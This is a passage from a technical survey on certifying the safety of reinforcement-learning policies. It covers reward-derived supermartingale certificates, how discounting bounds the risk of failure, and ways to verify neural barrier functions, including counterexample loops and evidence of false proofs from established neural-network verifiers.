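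A developer would therefore use two rewards, one to train the policy with an existing method and a certifying reward under which to estimate that policy's value. If the specification isn't in the recurring-target form, the certifying reward depends on the policy, because $U$ contains the states from which the policy never visits $A$ or $B$ again. Abate and colleagues say that computing such sets is generally unrealistic. For "never crash", the set contains exactly the states from which the policy is safe, so the developer would need to know those states before writing down the reward.

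### A reward taken from the specification

The second design avoids this problem. It pays $r_B$ in $B$, charges a penalty $r_A$ in states that are in $A$ but not in $B$, and gives 0 elsewhere. The discount factor also depends on the state. It is $\gamma$ where there is a reward or a penalty, and 1 elsewhere, so time that passes outside $A$ and $B$ doesn't count. The premises are:

1. The system starts in a set $I$ and never leaves it, both with probability one.
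2. From every state in $I$, the expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$ is at most some constant $\bar H$.
3. The discount factor depends on the state as described.
4. The rewards are as described, and their ratio satisfies

$$\frac{r_B}{r_A} \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^{\bar H+1}}-1\right).$$

Then $W = \frac{r_B}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi$ is a Streett supermartingale. Outside $A$ and $B$ there is no reward or discounting, so $W$ stays the same on average. Each step in $A$ incurs a penalty that the next state's value no longer includes, so $V^\pi$ should rise. The proof has to show that it rises by at least a fixed amount.

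For $\bar H = 7$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio must be at least 8.4. Abate and colleagues choose $r_B = 10$ and $r_A = 1$ for the halving example, so the premise holds. The choice makes little difference there, because $B$ is empty and no state receives $r_B$. The values are the negatives of $W$ in the table above, so both designs produce the same certificate up to a constant.

When $B$ isn't empty, the required ratio grows exponentially with $\bar H$, from 176 at $\bar H = 100$ to about 15,000 at $\bar H = 500$. A direct argument shows that the designer doesn't need to know $\bar H$. Needing it would undermine the design's main advantage, since $\bar H$ depends on the policy and the environment and can't be determined from the specification.

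Let $L = -r_A/(1-\gamma)$, the value of paying the penalty forever. Let $m(s)$ again be the average value one step after $s$. At a state in $A$ but not in $B$, the Bellman equation gives

$$m(s) - V^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\left(m(s) - L\right).$$

So we only need to show that values stay above $L$ by a fixed amount. Suppose a run incurs $n$ penalties and then either reaches $B$ or incurs no more. The $n$ penalties add up to $L - \gamma^n L$. If the run reaches $B$, it receives $r_B$ and then, in expectation, at least $\gamma L$, which add up to at least $L + r_A + r_B$. Its total is then at least $L + \gamma^n(r_A + r_B)$. If the run never reaches $B$, its total is $L + \gamma^n r_A/(1-\gamma)$. In both cases the total exceeds $L$ by at least $\gamma^n r_A$, and the average of $\gamma^n$ is at least $\gamma^{\bar H}$. So $W$ falls by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar H} r_A$, however small $r_B$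 is.

Raising $r_B$ to at least $\gamma r_A/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 times the penalty for $\gamma = 0.99$, ensures that no state in $B$ has a negative value. The guaranteed decrease is then $\gamma^{\bar H} r_A$, as in the published theorem, and is a hundred times the weaker one. The same ratio works for every $\bar H$. The direct argument also avoids a gap in the published proof, which separates the runs that visit $A$ infinitely often from the rest and applies the bound $\bar H$ to each group. The premise bounds only the average over all runs, so the average within one group can exceed $\bar H$.

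### Values that the Bellman equation leaves open

Another difficulty with the second design is that its Bellman equation can have wrong solutions. Without discounting, the equation for a state that gives no reward and leads only to itself is $V = V$, so every number solves it. Xuan and colleagues give an example with a similar reward. From the starting state, one action leads to a target and the other to an empty state, and the system stays forever in whichever it reaches. The target has value 1 and the empty state has a true value of 0, but a training method may arrive at 2 for the empty state, and the resulting policy would then choose the action that leads there.

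In the settled states of Abate and colleagues' example, repeated Bellman updates never shrink an error in the value, because the system never visits $A$ or $B$ again and so the discount never applies. This contradicts their claim that, given their premise about visits to $A$, the updates still shrink errors eventually. Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution becomes unique if the value is set to 0 in every closed group of states that contains no target. For the second design, this means setting it to 0 wherever the policy never visits $A$ or $B$ again. But to do so the developer has to find those states, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary. A table of values that starts at 0 keeps the correct value in those states, but a neural network may not, because training on other states also changes its output there.

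A wrong solution may still be good enough for certification. Suppose a training method gives the settled states in the halving example the value $c$ instead of 0. The state $n$ steps away then gets the value $\gamma^n(c+100) - 100$, and $W$ falls by $\gamma^{n-1}(1 + c/100)$ at the next step. With the constant $r_B/(1-\gamma) = 1{,}000$, all the conditions hold whenever $-100 < c \le 1{,}000$. The same error could still mislead a program that uses the values to choose between actions.

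### Eight specifications on a slippery grid

Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 maze with walls, holes and five marked zones, a to e. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. A policy can also stay in place without risk. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that doesn't. They computed the values exactly by solving linear equations and checked the certificate's conditions at every state the policy could reach. Then they computed the probability of success independently with PRISM, an established program for verifying finite random systems.

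| Specification | Automaton states | Streett pairs | Success probability of the failing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach b | 2 | 1 | 0.176 |
| Reach b, never enter a hole | 3 | 1 | 0.453 |
| Eventually stay in e, never enter a hole | 3 | 2 | 0.105 |
| Visit b again and again | 2 | 1 | 0.217 |
| Visit a and b again and again, never enter a hole | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| If a or b recurs forever, eventually avoid e | 7 | 2 | 0.021 |
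| Reach c, then d, keep visiting a and b, never enter a hole | 6 | 1 | 0.077 |
| If a recurs forever, so does b or c | 3 | 1 | 0.074 |

The certificates of all eight policies that satisfied the specification passed the check, and PRISM computed a success probability of 1 for each of these policies. All eight policies that did not satisfy the specification failed the check.

With exact values in a finite system, the check must pass exactly when the policy satisfies its specification almost surely. Such a policy also has bounded expected times, so the theorems apply and the check passes. A failing policy can't pass, because the certificate is sound. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the proofs and the program contain no serious mistake, but it doesn't show how the method performs where it would be useful, since PRISM can already answer the question in a maze of this size.

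The researchers didn't test continuous states or values learned from experience, and they leave both to future work. According to their survey of related work, neural networks have produced certificates for stability, for reaching a target, and for doing so while avoiding danger. No data-driven method yet produces certificates for the full range of temporal-logic specifications.

### What the theorems presuppose

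Both theorems assume that the policy already satisfies the specification almost surely. As Abate and colleagues reply, a passed check is valid even without this premise, but a failed check is harder to interpret. A failure means that one of the premises is false if the values are exact, but with a learned value function it may also mean that the network is inaccurate while the policy is fine. Abate and colleagues say that how to locate and correct the errors is an open question.

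The invariant $I$ is harder to do without, because it is part of the check. The method in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* lets a solver search for the invariant, the function and the policy together, if the developer specifies their general form. The value function replaces only one of these three, and Abate and colleagues describe finding the invariant as outside the scope of their work. The second theorem therefore adds very little for "never crash", where the invariant alone proves the property.

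Discounting adds another limitation, because a discounted value function is bounded and therefore so is $W$. By the soundness argument for Streett supermartingales, the expected number of visits to $A$ before $B$ is at most $W(s)/\varepsilon$. If $W$ is bounded, this expectation must have one bound that holds for all states in $I$. *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* describes a counter that has no such bound. It counts down by 1 until it reaches 0, then jumps to 2 with probability 1/2, to 4 with probability 1/4, to 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. $W(x) = x$ proves that the counter keeps returning to 0. But it takes $x$ steps to get from $x$ to 0, and $x$ can be arbitrarily large, so no discounted value function can serve as a certificate. This problem is unlikely for a robot in a room, but may well arise in a system whose backlog of work can grow without limit.

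### What discounting costs when failure is only unlikely

Many policies that a developer wants to use have a small risk of failure. An almost-sure certificate can't exist for them, and the check in the maze gave the same result for a policy that succeeds 83 percent of the time and one that succeeds 2 percent. A value function can still bound the risk, but the bound depends on how the value is discounted.

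Suppose a failed system stays failed, and a policy receives the second design's penalty at every step after failure. Before failure there is no reward and no discounting, so dividing a state's value by $L$ gives the probability of ever failing from that state. For the vehicle with unreliable brakes, this gives a bound of 2.97 percent at (3,3) over an infinite horizon.

Standard training methods discount every step. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until failure, and let

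$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^{\tau} \mid S_0 = s\right],$$

where runs that never fail count as 0. This is the value function for a reward of 1 at the moment of failure. If the system fails within $T$ steps, $\gamma^\tau$ is at least $\gamma^T$. So $F(s)$ is at least $\gamma^T$ times the probability of failing within $T$ steps, which gives

$$\Pr(\tau \le T) \le \frac{F(s)}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

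Tan and colleagues' value function, which counts surviving steps, contains the same information. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a survival value of 99.9 out of a possible 100 corresponds to $F \approx 0.001$. The guarantee weakens quickly as the period it covers gets longer.

| Steps $T$ | Bound on the probability of failure for $F = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 0.27% |
| 300 | 2.0% |
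| 500 | 15% |
| 688 or more | none (the formula exceeds 100%) |

$F$ alone doesn't support a better bound. A policy that fails at exactly step 500 with probability 15.2 percent, and otherwise never fails, has $F = 0.001$. Policies with very different risks have the same $F$. One fails at the first step with probability 0.1 percent and is safe from then on. Another fails at each step with probability 1 in 99,000, so it has a 0.5 percent chance of failing within 500 steps and is certain to fail eventually. A policy that always fails at step 688 has an $F$ slightly below 0.001.

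The bound doesn't require exact values. It holds for any non-negative function $F$ that is at least 1 in failed states and satisfies

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[F(S_1)\mid S_0=s] \le F(s)$$

in all others, because $\gamma^t F(S_t)$ then doesn't rise on average until the system fails. A checker can test this condition one step at a time, as with any other certificate. It is weaker than the supermartingale condition, since it lets $F$ grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step, and over $T$ steps these factors multiply to the $1/\gamma^T$ in the bound.

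A developer who knows the system will run for $T$ steps can set $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$, so that discounting weakens the bound by a factor of only about 2.7. For 10,000 steps, $\gamma = 0.9999$, and the network has to predict failures thousands of steps ahead.

For a system without a known end, the developer needs the undiscounted version, whose Bellman equation has more than one solution. For example, the function that is 1 everywhere is a solution but gives no information about the risk. However, any non-negative solution that is at least 1 in failed states is also a supermartingale, so it never understates the probability of failure. If training converges to the wrong solution, the resulting bound is therefore too cautious, provided the function passes the check.

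## From exact values to trained networks

In the maze, a computer could solve for the exact values. On a larger system, a developer has only a network that approximates the value function, and training makes this network accurate on average over the states in its data. A certificate has to meet its conditions at every state, so a network with a tiny average error may still fail as a certificate.

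### One wrong value among 44

Under the 0–1 reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, the vehicle's values are 10 in the 40 recoverable states, 1 at (2,3) and 0 in the other three irrecoverable states. Suppose a network gets all of these right except (2,3), where its estimate is 8. Its average error over the 44 states is 7/44, or about 0.16, less than 2 percent of the highest value. But with the threshold at 5, $h = V - 5$ is 3 at (2,3), so the network marks that state as safe although a crash from it is certain. A filter that relies on this estimate would compute a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$ for accelerating at (5,2), instead of 1.9, and would allow it.

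More training may not correct the error. In every recoverable state, some action still has an estimated value of 10, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate never enters (2,3). It collects the full reward and generates no data from the one state where the network is wrong.

The one-step check finds the error at (2,3), where $h$ is 3. The best action there is to brake, which leads to (0,2), where $h$ is −5. The barrier condition doesn't allow $h$ to go from 3 to a negative number for any $\alpha$, so the function fails.

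The average error also doesn't distinguish this mistake from a harmless one. If the network were right at (2,3) but gave the parked state (10,0) a value of 3 instead of 10, the average error would again be 0.16. The function would cover 39 states instead of 40, but it would still be a valid barrier function, because every state it marks as safe has an action that leads to another such state.

Training can miss a whole region of a continuous state space with many dimensions. Suppose every state variable runs from 0 to 1 and the network is wrong inside a box with sides of length 0.1. In two dimensions, the box fills 1 percent of the space, and a million random training states include about 10,000 from it. In six dimensions, a million states include one from the box on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that they include none.

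Some training methods give extra weight to the worst mistakes. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) average their training loss over random samples but add a term for the unsafe samples with the highest outputs, which are the worst mistakes because higher outputs indicate safety. This helps only with mistakes that appear in the samples. Other researchers skip formal checks and expect violations to disappear with more data. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) object that such methods can't give rigorous guarantees.

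### Searching for a violation

A checker can't visit infinitely many states one by one, but it can ask whether any state violates the conditions. For a barrier function $h$ and a policy $\pi$, such a state would satisfy

$$h(s) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad h(f(s,\pi(s))) < (1-\alpha)\,h(s).$$

A constraint solver treats this as a system of equations and inequalities. It either finds a solution, which is a counterexample to the certificate, or proves that none exists, so the condition holds everywhere.

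The difficulty comes from the neurons. In a ReLU network, the most common kind in this work, each neuron computes $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. If we fix which neurons have a positive $z$, the network becomes a linear function, and for linear dynamics a standard algorithm can quickly decide whether a violation exists. But with $N$ neurons, there are up to $2^N$ combinations to check. Mandal and colleagues check a policy with 40 neurons and a certificate with 60. The certificate appears twice in the condition, once for the present state and once for the next, so the solver has to handle 160 neurons and up to about $10^{48}$ combinations.

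Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. As Marzari and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of famously hard problems. One of these is satisfiability, and a short construction shows the connection. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true, for example "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". Let the variables be network inputs between 0 and 1, and replace "not $x$" with $1-x$. Each clause becomes the smaller of 1 and the sum of its terms. To discourage values between 0 and 1, subtract the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$ for each variable. ReLU neurons can compute both expressions:

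$$\min(1,z) = 1 - \max(0,1-z), \qquad \min(x,1-x) = x - \max(0,2x-1).$$

With $m$ clauses, the network's output can reach $m$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So a checker that can always decide whether the output reaches $m$ can also solve every satisfiability problem. Trained networks may be easier to check than this worst case, but a developer can't count on that for a particular network.

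*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of combinations by checking only the boundary of the safe region, where $h = 0$. In continuous time, a system can't leave the region without crossing this boundary. A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces on which $h$ is linear, so $h$ increases in a constant direction within each piece. The region is invariant if, on each piece of the boundary, the system never moves in a direction that lowers $h$. To find these pieces, the algorithm takes one state with positive $h$ and one with negative $h$ and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches the boundary. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it has found them all.

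An earlier exact method, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), also checks every combination of pieces that meet at a point, which can be $2^n - 1$ combinations for $n$ pieces. Ren and colleagues' method checks at most the $n$ pieces themselves. They tested both methods on 24 candidate networks for four systems, and theirs proved or refuted every candidate. The earlier method verified five of the seven candidates for the two-dimensional system, but on all the others it either gave no answer or ran out of memory.

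The running times increase steeply with both the size of the network and the number of state variables:

| Neurons in hidden layers | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.9 s | 5.3 s | 88 s | not tested |
| 96 + 96 | 13 min | 5.5 h | not tested | not tested |
| 8 + 8 | not tested | not tested | 7.8 s | 5.8 min |
| 12 + 12 | not tested | not tested | 55 s | 8.6 h |

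The four-dimensional system is linear, which makes each piece much easier to check, so some of the increase from 55 seconds to 8.6 hours comes from the six-dimensional system's nonlinear equations and not only from its higher dimension. Still, a network with 24 neurons is tiny by the standards of reinforcement learning.

### Bounds and splitting

A checker can compute bounds on a network's output instead of computing exactly what the network does. Suppose a network computes $y = \max(0,x) - x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that $y$ is never negative. The simplest method tracks a range for each quantity. Here $\max(0,x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and $-x$ lies between −1 and 1, so the method concludes that $y$ lies between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is too wide because it allows the two terms to use different values of $x$.

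Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. Over the whole interval, it gives a range of −1 to 1 for $y$, which is better but still doesn't prove the claim. But if the checker splits the interval at 0, the neuron is linear on each half. On the left, $y = -x$, and on the right, $y = x - x = 0$, so the claim is proved. Splitting would never have been enough with simple ranges, because on a piece of width $w$ to the right of 0, the lower bound on $y$ is still $-w$.

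Vertovec and colleagues apply this idea to barrier functions in continuous time, where the condition depends on how fast $h$ changes. The checker must therefore bound the network's slope as well as its output. It bounds the slope of each layer and combines the results, and it bounds the system's equations in a similar way. It divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and computes bounds for each. If the lower bound shows that the condition holds, that piece needs no further checking. If the upper bound shows a violation, the checker rejects the candidate. Otherwise, it splits the piece along its longest edge and checks the new pieces. The pieces are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once.

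The method certified all six benchmark networks, on systems with two to four state variables. For comparison, the researchers gave the same networks to dReal, a constraint solver that handles functions such as sines and exponentials.

| Neurons in hidden layers | Pieces examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 + 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 11 min |
| 64 + 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 30 min |
| 64 + 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
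| 128 + 256 + 128 | 9,142 | 2.4 min | timed out |
| 64 + 64 + 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64 + 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | not applicable |

Where dReal finished, it took more than 300 times as long. The size of the network is a poor guide to how many pieces the checker needs. In the table, networks with the same 128 neurons needed between 1,432 and 3 million, depending on the system. Vertovec and colleagues report that the checker has to split most where the network's output or the barrier condition is close to zero, because even a small error in the bounds leaves the sign undecided there.

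These networks have many more neurons than the ones Ren and colleagues could check in a similar time, but the methods solve different problems. Vertovec and colleagues' benchmark networks use a smooth function in place of ReLU, and their checker can be inconclusive for a valid certificate if the condition holds with too little margin. The safety requirements also differ from those in earlier experiments. One of the six benchmarks is a cart with a pole, like the task on which Tan and colleagues trained their value networks, but it restricts only the cart's position, so the pole may lean at any angle within the modelled range of 30 degrees.

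### Grids and the cost of dimensions

The simplest way to cover a continuous region is with a grid, which works if there is a known bound on how fast the function can change. Let $g(s) = h(f(s,\pi(s))) - (1-\alpha)h(s)$, which must be at least 0 wherever $h(s) \ge 0$. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g$ if moving a distance $\delta$ changes $g$ by at most $L\delta$. So if $g$ is at least $L\delta$ at a grid point, it can't be negative anywhere within distance $\delta$ of that point. If every state in the region is that close to a grid point that passes this test, checking finitely many points proves the condition for the whole region.

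The number of evaluations depends on the margin. If $g$ is at least $m$ at the grid points, the checker can use $\delta = m/L$. For state variables between 0 and 1, with distance measured as the largest difference in any variable, it needs $L/(2m)$ points along each dimension, and so

$$\left(\frac{L}{2m}\right)^{n}$$

points in $n$ dimensions. With $L = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, this is $50^n$.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
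|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 s |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 s |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4.3 h |
| 12 | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 7.7 million years |

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ makes this worse. Multiplying the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch its input gives a valid constant for the network, but it is usually much too large because no single input is stretched by the maximum at every layer. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of 2 doubles the number of points along every dimension, which multiplies the total by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

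Checking a grid also can't prove a condition that holds with no margin. The braking-distance function has no margin at (3,3), where it is 0 before and after braking. This is one reason to train a certificate to satisfy its conditions with a small margin, as Mandal and colleagues do.

Adaptive splitting needs far fewer pieces than a uniform grid because it uses large pieces wherever the condition clearly holds. But the pieces along the boundary of the safe region have to be small, and the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the state space. Even if only the boundary needed a fine grid in the example above, twelve dimensions would still require around $50^{11}$ pieces.

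Luo and Ma (2022) report in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that an earlier method that divided the state space into cells handled only two-dimensional problems. In a random system, the checker must also bound the certificate's average over all possible next states, which adds work for every cell. Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee (2023) and Badings and colleagues (2025) work on such systems, and Vertovec and colleagues cite both as examples of refinement with boxes.

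### Learning from counterexamples

A failed check usually produces a state that violates the conditions, which a developer can use for further training. For the vehicle, the checker would return (2,3), and the developer would add it to the training data. Retraining would lower the network's estimate there, but it might also lower the estimate for the neighbouring state (3,3), which is recoverable. The developer therefore has to repeat the check and the retraining until the check passes. Sometimes the failure comes from the policy, which then has to change as well. If the policy accelerates at (5,2), for example, no valid certificate for it can include that state.

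Mandal and colleagues built such a loop for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another one. The state has four dimensions, which describe the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Ordinary training was unreliable on this task. They trained seven policy networks of different sizes and tested each from 4,000 random starting positions. Six of them docked in at least 99 percent of trials, but across all seven, the share of trials that obeyed the speed limit ranged from 5 to 100 percent, with no clear relation to network size.

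Their certificate has to prove docking as well as safety. It is a function $V$ with constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

- $V$ is at most $\beta$ at every starting state,
- $V$ is at least $\alpha$ at every unsafe state,
- wherever $V$ is at most $\beta$ and the spacecraft has not yet docked, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$.

Low values are safe here, unlike with the barrier function $h$. From a starting state, $V$ only falls, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. $V$ also has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever and the spacecraft must eventually dock. The certificate doesn't give a useful deadline, though. The guaranteed fall per step, $\varepsilon$, is $10^{-7}$, so a fall of 1 could take ten million steps. In simulation, most of the policies docked in about 50 to 60 steps.

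The loop starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, then trains policy and certificate together until the average violation on the training states is exactly zero. It passes both to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the loop samples states around it, adds them to the data and trains again at a lower learning rate. It ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, or after twelve hours. Every counterexample comes from networks with no violations on their training data, so a perfect training score does not prove that the certificate is valid.

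The researchers tested the plain loop on five square starting regions, from 2 by 2 metres to 10 by 10, with five runs each. Only one run produced a verified certificate, for the smallest region. They then fixed the certificate's values in the docked and unsafe states by hand, so the network had to learn only the rest. With this change, all five runs succeeded for the 4-by-4 square, taking two hours on average. Some succeeded for the 6-by-6 square, but none did for the two largest regions.

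To cover a larger region, they split the task into stages. The first certificate covers a small region around the target. Each later policy starts from a larger region but only has to reach the states covered by the previous certificate, where the previous policy takes over. With five stages, they produced a verified proof for a 22-by-22-metre square in a little over 5.7 hours. Nearly all runs of the loop finished, but their times varied considerably.

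Dividing the task reduces what each certificate has to cover, but every stage still needs a check over four dimensions. The policy and certificate networks are also small, because the researchers looked for the smallest ones that would let the loop finish in reasonable time. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the difficulty of verification to the certificate rather than removing it, since checking the certificate runs into the same scaling problems as checking any other network.

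### Joint training

A counterexample shows where a certificate fails but not how to change the policy so that a certificate exists. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure of failure that shows how to change the policy. For the current policy, a solver relaxes all the conditions on a certificate by the smallest amount $c$ that lets it find one. If $c$ is 0, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, the training program computes how $c$ would change with each policy parameter, and adjusts the parameters to both raise the reward and lower $c$.

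This requires a solver whose answer changes smoothly with the policy, so Wang and colleagues use polynomials instead of neural networks for the certificates. The solver can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$. The policies are also simple: each is a weighted sum of a few fixed terms.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four systems with two to six state variables, including a pendulum and a car that must stay in its lane. They looked for barrier functions to prove safety and for Lyapunov functions, which never rise along a run, to prove stability. The method found all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, followed by a search for a certificate after each training iteration, found only one, a Lyapunov function for the car. In one of the four systems, its policy was still unsafe after 100 iterations,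 so no safety certificate could exist. In the other failures, the search found no certificate of degree 6 or less, which doesn't show whether one exists. The new method isn't guaranteed to succeed either. Wang and colleagues point out that lowering $c$ and raising the reward can require conflicting changes to the policy, and that the solver can't find every valid certificate.

Luo and Ma also train policy and certificate together, but they use neural networks and replace the proof with a search for the worst violation. They build two of the barrier conditions into the form of the function:

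$$h(s) = 1 - \log\left(1 + e^{\,u(s)-u(s_0)}\right) - B(s).$$

Here $u$ is the network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a handmade function that is above 1 on unsafe states and close to 0 on typical safe ones. The logarithm is never negative, so $h$ is negative on every unsafe state, whatever the network computes. At the starting state the logarithm is $\log 2$, so $h$ is about 0.31. Training only has to ensure that no step leads from a state with $h \ge 0$ to one with $h < 0$.

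To lower the worst violation rather than the average, the program keeps a collection of candidate states and moves each one, partly at random, towards larger violations. It then adjusts the network to reduce the violations it has found. The search may get stuck at a local maximum, so finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists. Luo and Ma say they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees.

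In their simulations, the method had no safety violations during training. The tasks have two to four state variables, and the method needs a safe initial policy, though that policy may earn almost no reward. Earlier methods that learn about danger by experiencing it caused hundreds of violations before they performed reasonably well, and at least 80 even on a simple two-dimensional pendulum. The result shows that searching for the worst case can work much better in practice than averaging, even without a proof.

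### Reading off a certificate or training one

A developer who wants a safety certificate can use the value function from reinforcement learning or train a separate network on the certificate's conditions. The value function takes little extra work to obtain, and a network can learn it without a model of the dynamics, although checking the certificate still requires one. A network that learns the value function also has a specific function to match, so it can't get a good training score by marking every state as unsafe.

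A network trained on the conditions can do that unless its training prevents it. Vertovec and colleagues penalise low outputs on safe samples, Luo and Ma reward larger certified regions, and Mandal and colleagues make sure the data contain enough of the starting states the certificate must cover.

Training on the conditions helps because the loss then measures what the checker will check, which the Bellman error doesn't. If a value network gives the parked state (10,0) a value of 12 instead of 10, training treats this as an error, although it makes no difference to safety. A certificate's loss can be zero for any function that meets the conditions with a small margin, so there are many acceptable functions a small network could learn, including smooth ones such as the braking distance. The value function for the 0–1 reward jumps at the boundary of the recoverable states, and nothing in a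 network's training makes its smoothed version of the jump satisfy the barrier condition.

Separate training also makes it easier to include the policy in the verification. Mandal and colleagues' loop checks the actions the trained policy takes, not just whether a safe action exists, and can change the policy if those actions are unsafe.

It is hard to tell from these experiments which approach produces more certificates that pass. Tan and colleagues compared value networks only with each other, on sampled states. Mandal and colleagues ran formal checks, as did Vertovec and colleagues, but only on networks trained to satisfy the certificate conditions. Wang and colleagues had a value function and a certificate for the same policy, but used the value function only to raise the reward. A direct comparison would need both kinds of network for the same system, tested with the same checker. CartPole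 has four state variables, and formal checks have succeeded on other systems with as many, so the number of dimensions would not rule out such a comparison.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by starting the counterexample loop with a trained value network and using the loop to correct the network's values at the states where the check fails. For the vehicle, one correction at (2,3) would be enough.

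## What the checker must be trusted for

The counterexample loop stops when the checker finds no more counterexamples, so its result is only as reliable as the checker. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, and complete if it never rejects a valid one or gives up on it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

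Only soundness matters for trust. A sound checker accepts only valid certificates, even if it rejects many valid ones. To be useful, it must also accept a fair share of the valid ones. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list Marabou as both sound and complete, and α,β-CROWN, another widely used verifier, as complete only if it can split the problem exhaustively or call a linear-programming solver. In practice every checker runs with a time limit, so even a complete one sometimes stops without an answer.

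It is also much easier to confirm a violation than its absence. A checker that finds a violation can supply the offending state, and anyone can run the system from there to check. But it usually supplies no evidence when it reports that there are no violations, so a false report of safety may go unnoticed.

### What "verified" depends on

The verifier checks a formula that represents the spacecraft. In Mandal and colleagues' work, this formula has to describe the dynamics, the trained policy, the certificate, and the starting, docked and unsafe states. A solution to the formula would be a violation of the certificate's conditions. If the verifier proves that no solution exists, the certificate is valid, provided the formula is correct.

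Either of two mistakes in specifying the vehicle problem would let the verifier accept a bad certificate. If someone swaps the limits on the speed, so that $v$ has to be at least 3 and at most 0, no state satisfies the formula, and the verifier correctly finds no violation for any certificate. If someone enters the unsafe set as $d < -1$ instead of $d < 0$, the function $d + 1 - v(v-1)/2$ meets every condition of a barrier function, although it marks the irrecoverable states (0,2) and (2,3) as safe.

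Safety certificates leave more room for such slips than most verification problems. Mandal and colleagues' certificate is a network inside a wrapper of ordinary code, which supplies the fixed values in the docked and unsafe states. The network may output anything in those states, so the researchers had to adjust the conditions before a verifier could check the network alone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of certificate problems for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The set's designers merged the dynamics, policy, constraints and certificate into one network so that standard verifiers could process it.

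The file format was part of the difficulty. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the old format couldn't express a property that applies the same network more than once, as the barrier condition does. It also had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted subtly different syntax. A new version with a formal grammar came out in 2026.

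Even if the formula is correct, the verdict depends on the solver's code, the arithmetic, and whether the network in the formula behaves like the one in use.

### False proofs from established verifiers

The competition gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false report that a property holds therefore earns full points unless another tool refutes it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which Marabou reported that it had proved every property in one benchmark, and no other participant could refute any of these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

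Testing verifiers on problems with known answers can catch such errors. The 2025 competition included a benchmark that turns 100 satisfiability problems into networks, much as in the construction described earlier. Zhou and colleagues instead trained 26 small classifiers with planted errors. The property to verify was that a classifier gives the same answer for all inputs close to a given one. They kept 206 cases with a known counterexample that strong search methods failed to find, so any claimed proof of the property in these cases had to be false.

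Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs, though only on a few types of network. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave up to ten each, depending on their settings, and on the same networks. Both computed bounds with the same software library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly, so checking one verifier's result with the other would not have exposed these errors. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its 2024 version gave no false proofs, but it doesn't support the type of network on which 19 of the 29 occurred.

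### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Each neuron in a network computes a sum, often of many terms, and different processors and software libraries add those terms in different orders. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different machines.

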